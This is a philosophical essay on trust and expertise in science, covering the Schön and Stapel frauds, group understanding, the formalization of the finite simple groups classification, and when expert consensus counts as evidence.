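Jan Hendrik Schön worked at Bell Labs, a famous industrial laboratory in New Jersey. In 2000 and 2001 he reported making organic crystals superconduct, or carry current without resistance, and building a transistor from a layer one molecule thick. At his peak he published a new paper about every eight days. His co-authors included Christian Kloc, who grew crystals for him, and Bertram Batlogg, a distinguished specialist in superconductors. Schön made almost all the devices and measurements himself and showed his co-authors the graphs.

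Other laboratories tried and failed to repeat Schön's work, but for a long time their failures did not expose him. Experimenters know that a difficult technique can depend on tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has put into words. According to Miller and Freiman, the sociologist Harry Collins found that researchers who doubt a result may trust it only after seeing that their peers have the necessary skill. Schön said he had applied a crucial insulating layer with a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. Physicists who could not reproduce his results could therefore suppose that they lacked his skill or equipment.

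In spring 2002, after a tip from inside Bell Labs, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen compared graphs in several of Schön's papers. Graphs that were supposed to come from different devices showed identical noise, the small random fluctuations in any measurement. Two real experiments would almost never produce the same noise. Schön said he had submitted the wrong graph by mistake, but Sohn and McEuen found more duplicates.

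Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University and asked for the original data. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks, had deleted most of his data files, and had no working devices to show. In September 2002 the committee found that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. He had reused data and produced some supposedly experimental curves from mathematical formulas. No co-author had witnessed any of his most important results. Bell Labs dismissed him, and *Science* and *Nature* together retracted 15 of his papers.

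Batlogg's dependence on Schön was at least partly translucent, since he knew enough to question the measurements closely. But expertise can't protect someone who doesn't ask to see the raw data. Bell Labs' reputation probably helped Schön too, because researchers may give a suspect claim more credit when it comes from a prestigious institution. Prejudice can also make people trust too little. Rolin notes that listeners sometimes discount competent women's claims because of their sex, and that this bias makes credentials a poorer guide to who deserves trust.

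Schön's claims were so spectacular that dozens of groups had a reason to test them. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist whose fraud became public in 2011, made less conspicuous claims. According to Uygun Tunç in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, Stapel designed whole experiments competently but invented the data instead of running them. He made the results agree with the leading theories in his field, so they aroused little suspicion. Journals eventually retracted 59 of his papers. Uygun Tunç argues that an expert should by definition be a reliable informant, which would exclude Stapel despite his skill. That definition might be better, but it would not have helped his colleagues recognize that he was unreliable.

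### Accountability in very large collaborations

Beasley's committee cleared Schön's co-authors of misconduct, but it questioned whether Batlogg had been critical enough of such extraordinary results. It's usually clear who should have looked at the data in a small group, but in collaborations the size of ATLAS and CMS, no single author can answer for every part.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Quill Kukla call research "radically collaborative" when it combines the work of many people with different training, none of whom can vouch for the whole. They worry mainly about ordinary judgement calls, not fraud. In a medical trial with many sites, doctors have to decide whether an ambiguous scan shows that a tumour has grown, or whether a patient who missed several doses still counts. Each decision makes one kind of error more likely and another less likely, and doctors at different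 sites may weigh those errors differently. A written protocol helps but cannot cover every case. By the time the paper appears, nobody can reconstruct all these decisions, so nobody can say how likely the result is to be wrong or defend it as a whole.

Kukla concludes in *Author TBD* (2012) that much of the best-regarded medical research is, in an important sense, unauthored. In ghostwriting, academics put their names to articles drafted by writers working for a drug company. Kukla regards this as an extension of practices that researchers already accept, whereas critics usually see it as a clear breach of the rules. Kukla also doubts that new procedures could easily secure accountability.

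Particle physicists have some advantages here, since they share much of their training and review each other's analyses before publication. But *Against Authorship*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, includes their field among those with no unified point of view from which anyone could justify the claims. It also raises the problem of how to credit a researcher who contributes an important analysis but disagrees with the conclusion. OPERA faced a version of this problem when several members left their names off the first paper because they thought the neutrino result was too preliminary.

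Some philosophers would replace authorship with separate roles, such as contributor, writer, spokesperson and guarantor. A guarantor could not have understood every component of OPERA's timing system, but can make sure that someone has inspected each one and that the original records survive. Nobody did this for Schön's work. The guarantor must also be able to accept responsibility. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen treats this ability as a condition of trust between scientists, and the condition causes difficulties when a machine supplies part of the result.

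### Can experts recognise experts in other fields?

The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that specialists can tell whom to rely on outside their own fields. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), he argues that each field has developed its own vocabulary and standards for a good argument. In one of his examples, the argument for a particular kind of nuclear reactor shielding may start from premises in particle physics, proceed through inferences in chemistry, and reach its conclusion in nuclear engineering. No one person can assess all the steps. Millgram thinks that an engineer who can't tell good arguments from bad in particle physics can't tell real particle physicists from impostors either.

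In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen accepts for the sake of argument that specialists can't understand each other's fields, but denies that this prevents them from recognising experts in those fields. Some fields have what Nguyen calls a litmus test, a kind of success that outsiders can see for themselves. Passengers who know no aeronautical engineering can see that planes rarely crash. Other fields have no such test but supply results to fields that do. Nuclear engineering depends on theoretical physics, so someone with good reason to trust the engineers has some reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen takes this idea from Philip Kitcher, who called it indirect calibration. It can also justify withdrawing trust, if the fields that rely on a theory begin to fail their own tests.

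This is a good answer to the claim that outsiders have nothing to go on, but it gives only coarse guidance. A safe reactor is evidence for the parts of physics its designers used, but it provides very little evidence about the Higgs boson. A field's success is also little evidence that an individual member is reliable. Schön had a doctorate, a post at Bell Labs, papers in the best journals and a field with an excellent record behind him. He failed a much more specific test, because nobody else could make his transistors work.

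Millgram also worries that experts in other fields are "logical aliens", who may reason in ways that an outsider would reject. Nguyen replies that people often consult experts because those experts think differently, and gives the example of trusting an accountant whose mind works quite unlike one's own.

Nguyen takes Millgram's worry about defeaters most seriously. A defeater is a condition under which an otherwise good argument fails. For example, a chemist might find that a material absorbs radiation well, but only below a certain temperature. An engineer who doesn't know about this limit could use the material somewhere too hot. This can happen even when the chemist is a genuine expert, if the engineer applies the result without the chemist's help. Millgram suggests that philosophers could translate between fields and that some people could train in two. Nguyen agrees that training in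 two fields helps where those fields meet often, but fears that translation may give outsiders false confidence in arguments they only half understand.

Nguyen's own proposal comes from computer programming, which divides software into modules that exchange only a few specified items and hide their inner workings from each other. For example, the inventors of a new blood test for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, could explain every detail to doctors and zoologists and let them adapt it. Or they could run a laboratory that accepts samples collected in a specified way and returns a single measurement with a list of warnings. The laboratory's users would have fewer chances to misapply the test, but they would understand less of it.

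Nguyen does not present this as a complete solution, and OPERA shows one way it can fail. The physicists who analysed the neutrino data relied on an earlier calibration for the delay in the optical fibre. That value had been correct until the connector came loose, and they could not detect the change from the data they received from the timing system.

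## Whether a community can understand what none of its members does

Nobody in the 1983 charm experiment could have vouched for every step behind the published figure, yet physicists treated it as known. According to Hardwig, either individual physicists know the figure without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it.

If only the community knows the figure, each physicist could say "we know" but not "I know", and "we" would mean the community as a whole rather than each of its members. Hardwig suspected that many philosophers would find this answer easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence. But it requires giving up the assumption that only individuals know things.

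The problem is harder for understanding than for knowledge. A theorist can plausibly know the number of charm events from a colleague's report, but doesn't understand how the pictures establish that number just because the colleague understands it. If no physicist understands how all the parts of a result fit together, then either nobody understands the whole result or the community understands it in some way that its members don't.

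### Counting the members who understand

Summativists hold that a community understands something if and only if a significant portion of its members understand it. Non-summativists hold that a community might understand something that few of its members do, or fail to understand something that many of them do. In *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, Kallestrup defends a mixed answer to the parallel question about knowledge, arguing that only some of what a group knows goes beyond anything its members know.

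Boyd, in *Group Understanding* (2021), argues that we can't tell whether a group understands something by counting the members who do. Two historians, Celine and Tamika, disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames invading tribes and Tamika blames corruption. In the example, either cause would have been enough, so each historian is partly right and has some understanding of the event. But together they can't give a consistent explanation, so Boyd concludes that the pair doesn't understand why Rome fell. This is plausible for two people who have to give a joint answer, but less plausible for a whole field, because historians who disagree in print may leave their readers better informed than any one of them would alone.

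It is also unclear what to count. Boyd adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Philip Pettit, which works like this for a bridge that collapsed because of a cracked bolt and a high wind together:

| Member | Accepts the bolt as a cause | Accepts the wind as a cause | Accepts the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

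If the members vote on each cause separately, the group accepts both and so has the full explanation, but if they vote on the explanation as a whole, the group rejects it. In a highly specialised science such as physics, even the separate votes would usually fail. Most physicists have never studied their colleagues' parts of an explanation, so although they don't reject those parts, no single part would get a majority.

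### What it would take for a group to grasp something

Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a naval ship, the USS *Palau*, and described how its crew anchored it safely after a serious malfunction. No one on the bridge could have kept control of the ship alone. Boyd thinks the simplest explanation of successes like this may be that a group can have knowledge, and in some cases understanding, that no member has.

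On Boyd's minimal account, anyone who understands a claim must represent it and the reasons that support it, get them right, and grasp how they are related. A team can divide the reasons among its members, but grasping is harder to divide, because it seems to take a single mind to see how two reasons bear on each other. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping, and answers it with an analogy. Four friends pull a man out of a river with a rope. None of them could keep hold of it alone, but together they grip it and can steer him round obstacles. In the same way, Boyd proposes, a group grasps a claim and the reasons for it when two conditions hold:

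- The group represents the claim and the reasons for it.
- The members rely on one another, and each recognises that they are contributing to a shared goal that they could not reach alone.

In a large laboratory, people need to rely on each other only within their own teams, as long as the teams also rely on each other.

Boyd compares two garages. At one, specialists in engines, brakes and wheels inspect each car in turn, trust each other's work and share what they find. At the other, equally skilled mechanics work haphazardly, redo each other's checks and hardly communicate. If bad brakes and poor alignment together make a car noisy, both garages may get rid of the noise, but only the cooperative one can tell the owner what caused it. According to Boyd, that garage has an understanding of car repair that none of its mechanics has. One objection is that the garage only produces this understanding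 and doesn't possess it. Boyd replies that someone or something must possess it, and no single mechanic does.

The example overstates the role of trust. OPERA's physicists found their loose connector only by rechecking their equipment, so redoing other people's checks isn't always a sign of poor understanding. The cooperative garage does better mainly because its mechanics talk to each other. When they discuss the noise, presumably one of them realises that the brakes and the alignment are causing it together. The garage's understanding of the noise then no longer goes beyond that of its members.

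If nobody realises it, it is hard to see what the garage understands. Yet Boyd's conditions seem to allow for such a group. Ten people could each hold one of the reasons for a claim, rely on the other nine and know that they need them, without any of them seeing how two of the reasons are related. Understanding is more demanding than having a collection of facts because it requires seeing how they are related, and saying that this group understands the claim would drop that requirement.

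In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) argues that to understand something is to have enough of the relevant abilities, such as explaining it in new words, recovering from a mistake and saying what would have happened in different circumstances. This definition avoids the question of where the grasping happens. People already judge each other's understanding by what they can do, because nobody can observe another person's private moment of insight. Groups have abilities too, and Delarivière asks when to credit these to the group and when to its members.

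Delarivière imagines several groups taking a written exam. In one class, randomly chosen people take turns adding answers, and the result is too disjointed to read as one thinker's work. Another class writes down whatever most of its members agree on. Its answers are coherent, but what most members think is enough to explain them, so "the class" is only shorthand for those members. In the most extreme case, every inhabitant of a planet plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet produces the expert's answers. The inhabitants' own opinions about the exam don't explain those answers, so Delarivière attributes the understanding to the planet.

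Real groups fall between these extremes. Delarivière compares them to texts. Credit for an anthology belongs mostly to its contributors, but someone who made a coherent novel out of single sentences from many books would deserve credit for the whole. Delarivière leaves open whether any existing group is enough like the novel to count as understanding something itself.

A test based on abilities has an advantage over Boyd's conditions, because a group that can't answer questions fails the test however well its members get on. Oddly, though, a laboratory that kept better records of who had contributed what would have a weaker claim under this test to understand anything as a group, because outsiders could trace its answers to individuals more easily.

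### Individuals who lean on others

Group understanding is an appealing idea partly because individuals are thought to have to achieve their understanding by themselves. If that were so, a result that took many people's work would have to belong to the group. Pritchard and others hold this view of individual understanding, which treats it like a winning shot in tennis, where the player gets the credit however much the coach helped. Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, thinks understanding is often more like a goal in football. Fabio Grosso scored for Italy against Germany in the 2006 World Cup from a pass by Andrea Pirlo that few other players could have made, and both deserve credit.

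Malfatti distinguishes several ways of depending on others. A traveller hears about a gate change from a stranger and then reads the new gate on the screen. The traveller needed the stranger's help but now has first-hand evidence. A theatregoer sitting behind a pillar learns from a neighbour that Othello has just killed Desdemona, and still depends on what the neighbour saw. Malfatti calls this continuing reliance synchronic dependence. In a third case, Sherlock Holmes tells Watson that a murder victim had travelled from Cardiff, and points to her damp coat when Watson asks how he knows. Watson could not have worked this out alone, but can follow the reasoning once Holmes explains it.

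Malfatti argues that people depend on others in all these ways for understanding as well as for knowledge. This is easy to accept for Watson and for any student with a good teacher. Synchronic dependence is more controversial, but ruling it out would be too strict. A mathematician who follows all of a theorem's proof except one intermediate result, which a colleague proved, surely understands a good deal about why the theorem is true, though one who took every step on trust would understand almost nothing.

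If individuals can understand things with this much help, there may be no need to suppose communities understand anything. Khalifa and Goldberg take this position, which they call fictionalism, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* (2025). They point to a review article in which two neuroscientists explain in one paragraph how hunger makes animals more aggressive. The paragraph draws on 12 publications by 67 co-authors. Khalifa and Goldberg see no reason to say that these people form a collective mind. The publications let individual readers understand more than they could have found out for themselves.

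According to Khalifa and Goldberg, a sentence saying that a community C understands a phenomenon P is best treated as loose talk. It is appropriate when at least one member, M, meets two conditions:

- M understands P partly because of social factors associated with C, such as shared data, instruments and standards.
- M has communicated this understanding in the way C's norms require, usually by publishing it.

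This is a proposal about how people should use such sentences, whatever they now mean by them. It also differs from a very lenient summativism that requires only one member to understand. If many members of a field understood something but none had published it, a summativist would say that the field understood it, but Khalifa and Goldberg would not.

They test the proposal on astronomy in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the planets travel around the sun. He built on earlier astronomers' work and published the result, so he meets both conditions. Under the proposal, it is therefore appropriate to say that "the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543", although the great majority of astronomers rejected the theory.

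Khalifa and Goldberg accept that this sounds wrong, but offer two replies. First, people readily say that Copernicus advanced the astronomy community's understanding in 1543, so it would be arbitrary to deny that the community had the understanding he advanced. Second, a speaker can add "though few of its members could appreciate this at the time" without contradiction. They conclude that the sentence normally suggests, but doesn't require, that the understanding is available to other members.

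Neither reply is very convincing. One can advance a community's understanding without bringing it far enough to count as understanding. And most people who ask whether a field understands something want to know exactly what Khalifa and Goldberg treat as a mere suggestion. An astronomer asked about the planets in 1543 would almost certainly have given the old answer. Khalifa and Goldberg's proposal would be more useful if it required that other competent members be able to take up and use the published explanation.

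Khalifa and Goldberg limit their claim to whole disciplines and don't discuss laboratories or teams of co-authors, so it could hold for neuroscience even if Boyd is right about the garage.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The theorem that Nielsen compared with the Large Hadron Collider is a good test of all these positions. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one rotation after another always gives one of the 24, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians can break every finite group down into simple groups, much as they can factorise whole numbers into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Much of the difficulty is in proving that the list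 is complete.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) traces the proof to a strategy that Richard Brauer emphasised in 1954. The strategy was based on involutions, which are operations that cancel themselves out when done twice, as a half-turn does. Brauer proposed to identify a simple group by studying the operations that commute with an involution, meaning those that can be done before or after it with the same result. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every simple group outside the most elementary family contains an involution, so Brauer's strategy could apply to all the difficult cases. Other mathematicians then worked through those cases, and the full proof came to roughly 15,000 pages.

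Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up a plan for the classification of finite simple groups and guided much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. But nobody had finished the proof for one class, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap in 2004.

By the early 1980s many specialists in finite groups understood the strategy of the proof, so a summativist can say that their community understood, in outline, why the list was complete. On the same view, mathematicians as a whole did not, because most of them work on other subjects. But no significant portion of either community ever understood the full proof, so a summativist has to say that mathematicians established the theorem without their community ever understanding all of it.

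Boyd's account allows a more generous answer. The mathematicians shared a goal, knew that they could not reach it alone and relied on each other's results. In 1983 they still didn't understand the full proof as a group, because part of it didn't exist. Once Aschbacher and Smith had supplied that part, the group could apparently understand a proof that no member had mastered. But the mathematicians had relied on each other just as much in 1983, and this had hidden the gap, since each could assume that someone else had dealt with the quasithin groups. Mutual reliance therefore looks more like a way of getting work done than a kind of grasping.

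On Delarivière's account, whether the community understands the proof depends on what it could do and how easily those abilities can be traced to individuals. The community could explain most parts of the proof on request and recover from a serious mistake. Most of these abilities are easy to trace, because the articles carry their authors' names and two identifiable people repaired the gap. Gorenstein did more than an anthology's editor usually does, since his plan determined which results people tried to prove. Even so, the community is much more like the anthology than the planet, and saying that it understands the proof is mostly shorthand for what its members understand.

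For Khalifa and Goldberg, it is appropriate to say "group theorists understand why the list is complete" if at least one group theorist understands this well enough for the purpose at hand. Gorenstein and Aschbacher surely understood the strategy and large parts of the detail that well. The requirement to communicate was not fully met in 1983, which is a sensible result, because nobody had published a complete treatment of the quasithin groups. But if understanding the theorem means mastering every page of the proof, no individual qualifies, and the sentence is inappropriate even as loose talk.

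Fictionalism therefore gives the best account of the strategy, but it doesn't explain the standing of the full proof. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) argue that any good account of that standing must be social. This seems right, since the case for the theorem depends on how mathematicians divided, checked and combined the work. But it doesn't follow that the community understands the full proof. It may be instead that different people understand different parts, and can work together to answer questions that involve several parts.

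### When the experts retire

That ability depends on the right people being available. Gorenstein worried about how well the scattered proof would serve later mathematicians. He began rewriting it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon so that future generations could scrutinise it, but died in 1992, before they had finished. Aschbacher is now 82, and many others who worked on the classification have died or retired.

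Their articles survive, but they wrote them for each other. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, by the journalist 韩扬眉 (Han Yangmei, 2026), describes what a team based at Tsinghua University found when it began translating parts of the proof into a form that a computer could check. Authors left out conditions they had stated earlier, or expected readers to recognise that two different definitions were equivalent. The team also had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic works. Experienced readers silently correct such problems, and may never have written down how.

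A summativist would say that the community's understanding shrinks as these readers die, unless enough younger mathematicians replace them. On Boyd's account, it could end even while the articles still exist, because the dead no longer rely on anyone. Khalifa and Goldberg require only one living member who understands, so on their view the loss could go unnoticed until the last such person had died. Malfatti's distinctions imply that the first people affected would be those who always left certain steps to an expert who has since retired, since they now have only the expert's articles, while people who learned the arguments from the expert still have them.

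In October 2026, Axiom, an AI company, released a version of the whole proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Its mathematicians and engineers directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and found 34 notable places where they had to depart from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026) that the published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, was flawed, and that they proved the theorem another way. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), dates the faulty argument to 1986. So even after 2004, the published proof contained a mistake that specialists had missed. The theorem was true all along, and understanding can survive some errors, so the mistake doesn't mean that nobody had understood why it was true.

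The Lean version partly protects the proof from loss, because a computer can check it without relying on anyone's memory, but it can't explain the strategy to a student. The repair also drew on people who still knew the old work. According to Huxiu, Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon on a new theorem to replace the faulty step, using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. The agents might have found that theory through the printed papers alone, but in 2026 they could still work with Solomon.

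## When agreement among experts is evidence

For anyone outside a field, agreement among its experts is often the best evidence available, but its strength depends on how the experts came to agree. Most of the mathematicians who accepted the classification of the finite simple groups in 1983, before its proof was complete, had not checked the proof. They relied on the same small group of specialists, so their agreement was little stronger as evidence than the word of those specialists alone.

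### A hundred and one judges

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about groups that settle a question with two possible answers by majority vote. He assumed that each member has the same probability p of being right, that p is more than one half, and that whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

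P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k members out of n.

Suppose three members are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 members the figure is about 75%, with 101 it is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. The effect reverses if members are right less than half the time. If each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

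### What shared influences do

Experts are rarely independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. People who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods, so whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's success tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. When every pair among n judges has correlation ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would among

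n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For 101 judges and a correlation of 0.2, that is 101/21, or about five. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68% of the time, a long way below 98%. Recruiting more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is exactly five. The 68% is only a guide, since the true figure depends on what the judges have in common.

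Shared evidence also limits how reliable a group can become. Suppose the evidence points the right way in nine cases out of ten. Each judge is right 60% of the time in those cases, but only 40% of the time in the tenth, where the evidence misleads. A majority of 101 judges will be right about 88% of the time overall, and adding more judges can't raise that above 90%.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges are competent and that their errors are independent. Dietrich (2008) concludes that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both assumptions at once. If we consider only cases in which the judges have the same evidence and background, nothing further connects their errors. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and most judges are wrong, so the competence assumption fails.

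The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that an expert's agreement with a claim is evidence for it only if the expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If an expert is right 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, their endorsement multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten such experts who independently endorse the claim multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If nine of them just follow the first, all ten together multiply the odds by only 1.5.

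But independence isn't the only thing that matters. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that critical discussion makes experts depend on each other but usually improves their conclusions, and that large groups get better results by dividing up the work. The members of ATLAS depended on each other for almost everything, and their joint result was far better than 3,000 separate attempts would have been.

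Agreement among scientists is weaker evidence when they adopt each other's opinions without adding any evidence of their own. In what mathematicians call the voter model, each person repeatedly adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. A connected group always ends up unanimous, even though nobody has looked at any evidence. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the chance that a view wins equals the share of people who held it at the start. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure in Scientific Research Networks* (David, 2012) adds experiments to this model, and researchers interpret their own results partly in light of what their colleagues think. They can still reach a consensus, but which one depends partly on who believed what early on.

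Near-unanimity is therefore harder to interpret than a large majority might seem. If 101 independent judges were each right 60% of the time, the chance that 96 or more would be right is far below one in a billion. So when 95% of a field agrees on a difficult question, either the evidence has become clear enough for almost every competent person to see what it supports, or something other than the evidence has led them to agree.

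### Rival explanations of a consensus

Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, treats each consensus as a historical event that needs an explanation. Shared knowledge is one possible explanation, and we should accept it only if it explains the agreement better than the alternatives do. According to Miller, Tucker asks whether anyone coerced the experts, as in the Soviet Union, where biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories risked being sent to labour camps. He also asks whether the group is large, and whether something its members share besides knowledge, such as an ideology or a financial interest, could explain their agreement.

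A group can pass this test and still be wrong. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that scientists often reach a consensus because different biases happen to push different people the same way. Miller's example is the belief, held for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria cause them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to support the bacterial theory, since it meant that one course of antibiotics could cure patients who would otherwise take antacids for years. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

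Tucker thinks that so many biases would rarely converge. Tucker's further claim, that a real consensus has no dissenters, is too strict. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. All 100 will accept it only about 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time. A few scientists have denied that HIV causes AIDS, and it would be odd to conclude that medicine has no consensus about it.

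Miller keeps Tucker's idea of comparing explanations but proposes different conditions for believing that knowledge is the best one:

- The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying, so that they are agreeing about the same thing.
- Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
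- The experts are socially diverse, which includes having different employers and sources of money.

Experts can meet the first condition without agreeing about everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics and expect the same experimental results. Miller would limit their consensus to what all the interpretations have in common.

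To show why varied evidence isn't enough, Miller imagines a consensus that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer. Surveys of patients and chemical studies of smoke both support it, and the studies share no obvious mistake. But tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them. The evidence looks the same, but the companies' money now explains the agreement at least as well as knowledge does. Diversity among the experts offers some protection against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

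All three conditions come in degrees. If a claim's supporters don't meet them, the claim may still be true and well supported, but their agreement isn't further evidence for it. Miller's second condition is the hardest for an outsider to apply, because scientists have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence, and judging whether the evidence fits together takes expertise, whereas employers and funding sources are easier to look up.

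### Ninety-five per cent

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, proposes to identify claims that will last as long as science does by looking only at the scientists, without judging the evidence. At least 95% of the relevant community must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and the community must be large, international and diverse. He maintains that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these criteria. They are meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that doesn't meet them may still be secure.

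That record is less impressive than it sounds. Few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the second half of the twentieth century, so there has been little time to overturn most of the claims that qualify. Nobody surveyed scientists about most older claims, so historians must estimate how many would have called them facts.

Even with a modern survey, the threshold can be awkward to apply. In June 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues wrote to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*). They asked for a response to a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19, which they chose as a baseline for what a consensus looks like. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed, according to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers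 new method to measure global scientific consensus*. Linköping University (2025) calls this result surprising, and it falls below Vickers's own threshold.

This may be partly because the survey covered physicists, chemists and Earth scientists as well as biologists and health scientists, so many respondents were laypeople on the question. Vickers and colleagues defend asking a broad group because researchers have sometimes used a narrow idea of the "true expert" to exclude important voices, and because a small set of specialists can become an echo chamber. Both are real dangers, but a broader sample also includes more people whose answers carry little information.

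The wording may matter too. In his 2024 review, *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Glenn Branch notes that scientists differ in how they use words like "true" and "fact". The palaeontologist Kevin Padian and the geneticist Jerry Coyne are both keen defenders of evolution, but Padian worried at length about Coyne calling a book *Why Evolution Is True*.

### Human-caused warming

The best-known figure for agreement among climate scientists, 97%, comes from a 2013 study in which John Cook and colleagues examined the abstracts of nearly 12,000 scientific papers. About two-thirds took no position on what is causing global warming. Of the rest, 97.1% accepted that people are causing it, 1.9% rejected this and 1.0% were uncertain. These are percentages of papers, so a scientist who published ten papers counted ten times.

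In a survey of 2,780 Earth scientists that Krista Myers and colleagues reported in 2021, 91% said that the planet is warming mostly because of human activity. Among the 153 whom the researchers had confirmed as climate experts, 98.7% said so. Whether the claim clears Vickers's threshold therefore depends on which scientists count as "relevant." Counting only climate experts seems right here, because an Earth scientist who studies volcanoes or minerals may know little more about the cause of the warming than a well-read physicist. But the researchers didn't ask respondents whether they would call the claim an established fact, which Vickers also requires.

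The claim does well on Miller's conditions. Climate scientists use the same physics of how gases absorb heat and the same statistical methods for finding trends. Their evidence comes from thermometers, ocean floats, glaciers, satellites and air trapped in old ice. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the air near the ground has warmed, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed both. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air has shifted in the direction expected from burning coal and oil. Different specialists collected most of this evidence, using different instruments.

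In the late 1970s and early 1980s, scientists at the oil company Exxon projected global warming much like that in academic studies, even though their employer would have benefited from a different answer. Governments with opposing interests in fossil fuels have also paid for research that reached the same conclusion. These findings count against some critics' suggestion that climate scientists agree because alarming results attract grants.

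Climate scientists are still not independent in Condorcet's sense, because many use the same temperature records and some of their computer models share code. Agreement among thousands of them could therefore be no stronger as evidence than agreement among far fewer independent judges. The variety of the evidence supports the conclusion much more strongly than the number of people who accept it does. The consensus also covers less than people sometimes suggest in public debate, because the same scientists still disagree about exactly how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause.

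### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He pointed to matching fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. Wegener had no convincing account of what could push a continent through the Earth's crust, and he thought Greenland was moving far faster than it is. Geologists began to change their minds in large numbers only in the 1960s, when studies of magnetism in the sea floor showed that new crust forms along ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. Today, as Vickers observes in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, we can use satellites to watch the continents move.

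Vickers argues that the rejection of continental drift, which looks like a strong counterexample to any rule that tells people to trust a scientific consensus, met neither of his criteria. Wegener had prominent supporters, including Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa, and many of the geologists who doubted drift presumably would not have called it an established fact that continents stay put. The leading geologists of the time also came mostly from Europe and North America, while du Toit, who worked in the southern hemisphere, had compared the rocks of South Africa and South America himself.

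Miller's second condition is easier to judge. Opponents of drift supposed that land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk, which would explain how the same land animals and plants had reached both sides of an ocean. But gravity measurements indicated that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could not easily sink into it. The evidence therefore did not even appear to point one way, as the condition requires, and a careful outsider could have noticed this in the 1920s.

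David Harker, another philosopher, asks what would have happened if the geologists had been a little more diverse and a little more confident. A false claim would then have met Vickers's criteria. Vickers answers that no such case has ever occurred, and suspects that a more diverse community would have been more cautious. He similarly argues that nineteenth-century physicists' confidence in classical physics does not count against his criteria, because they were not diverse enough. About 99% of them were male, and they came from a few Western countries.

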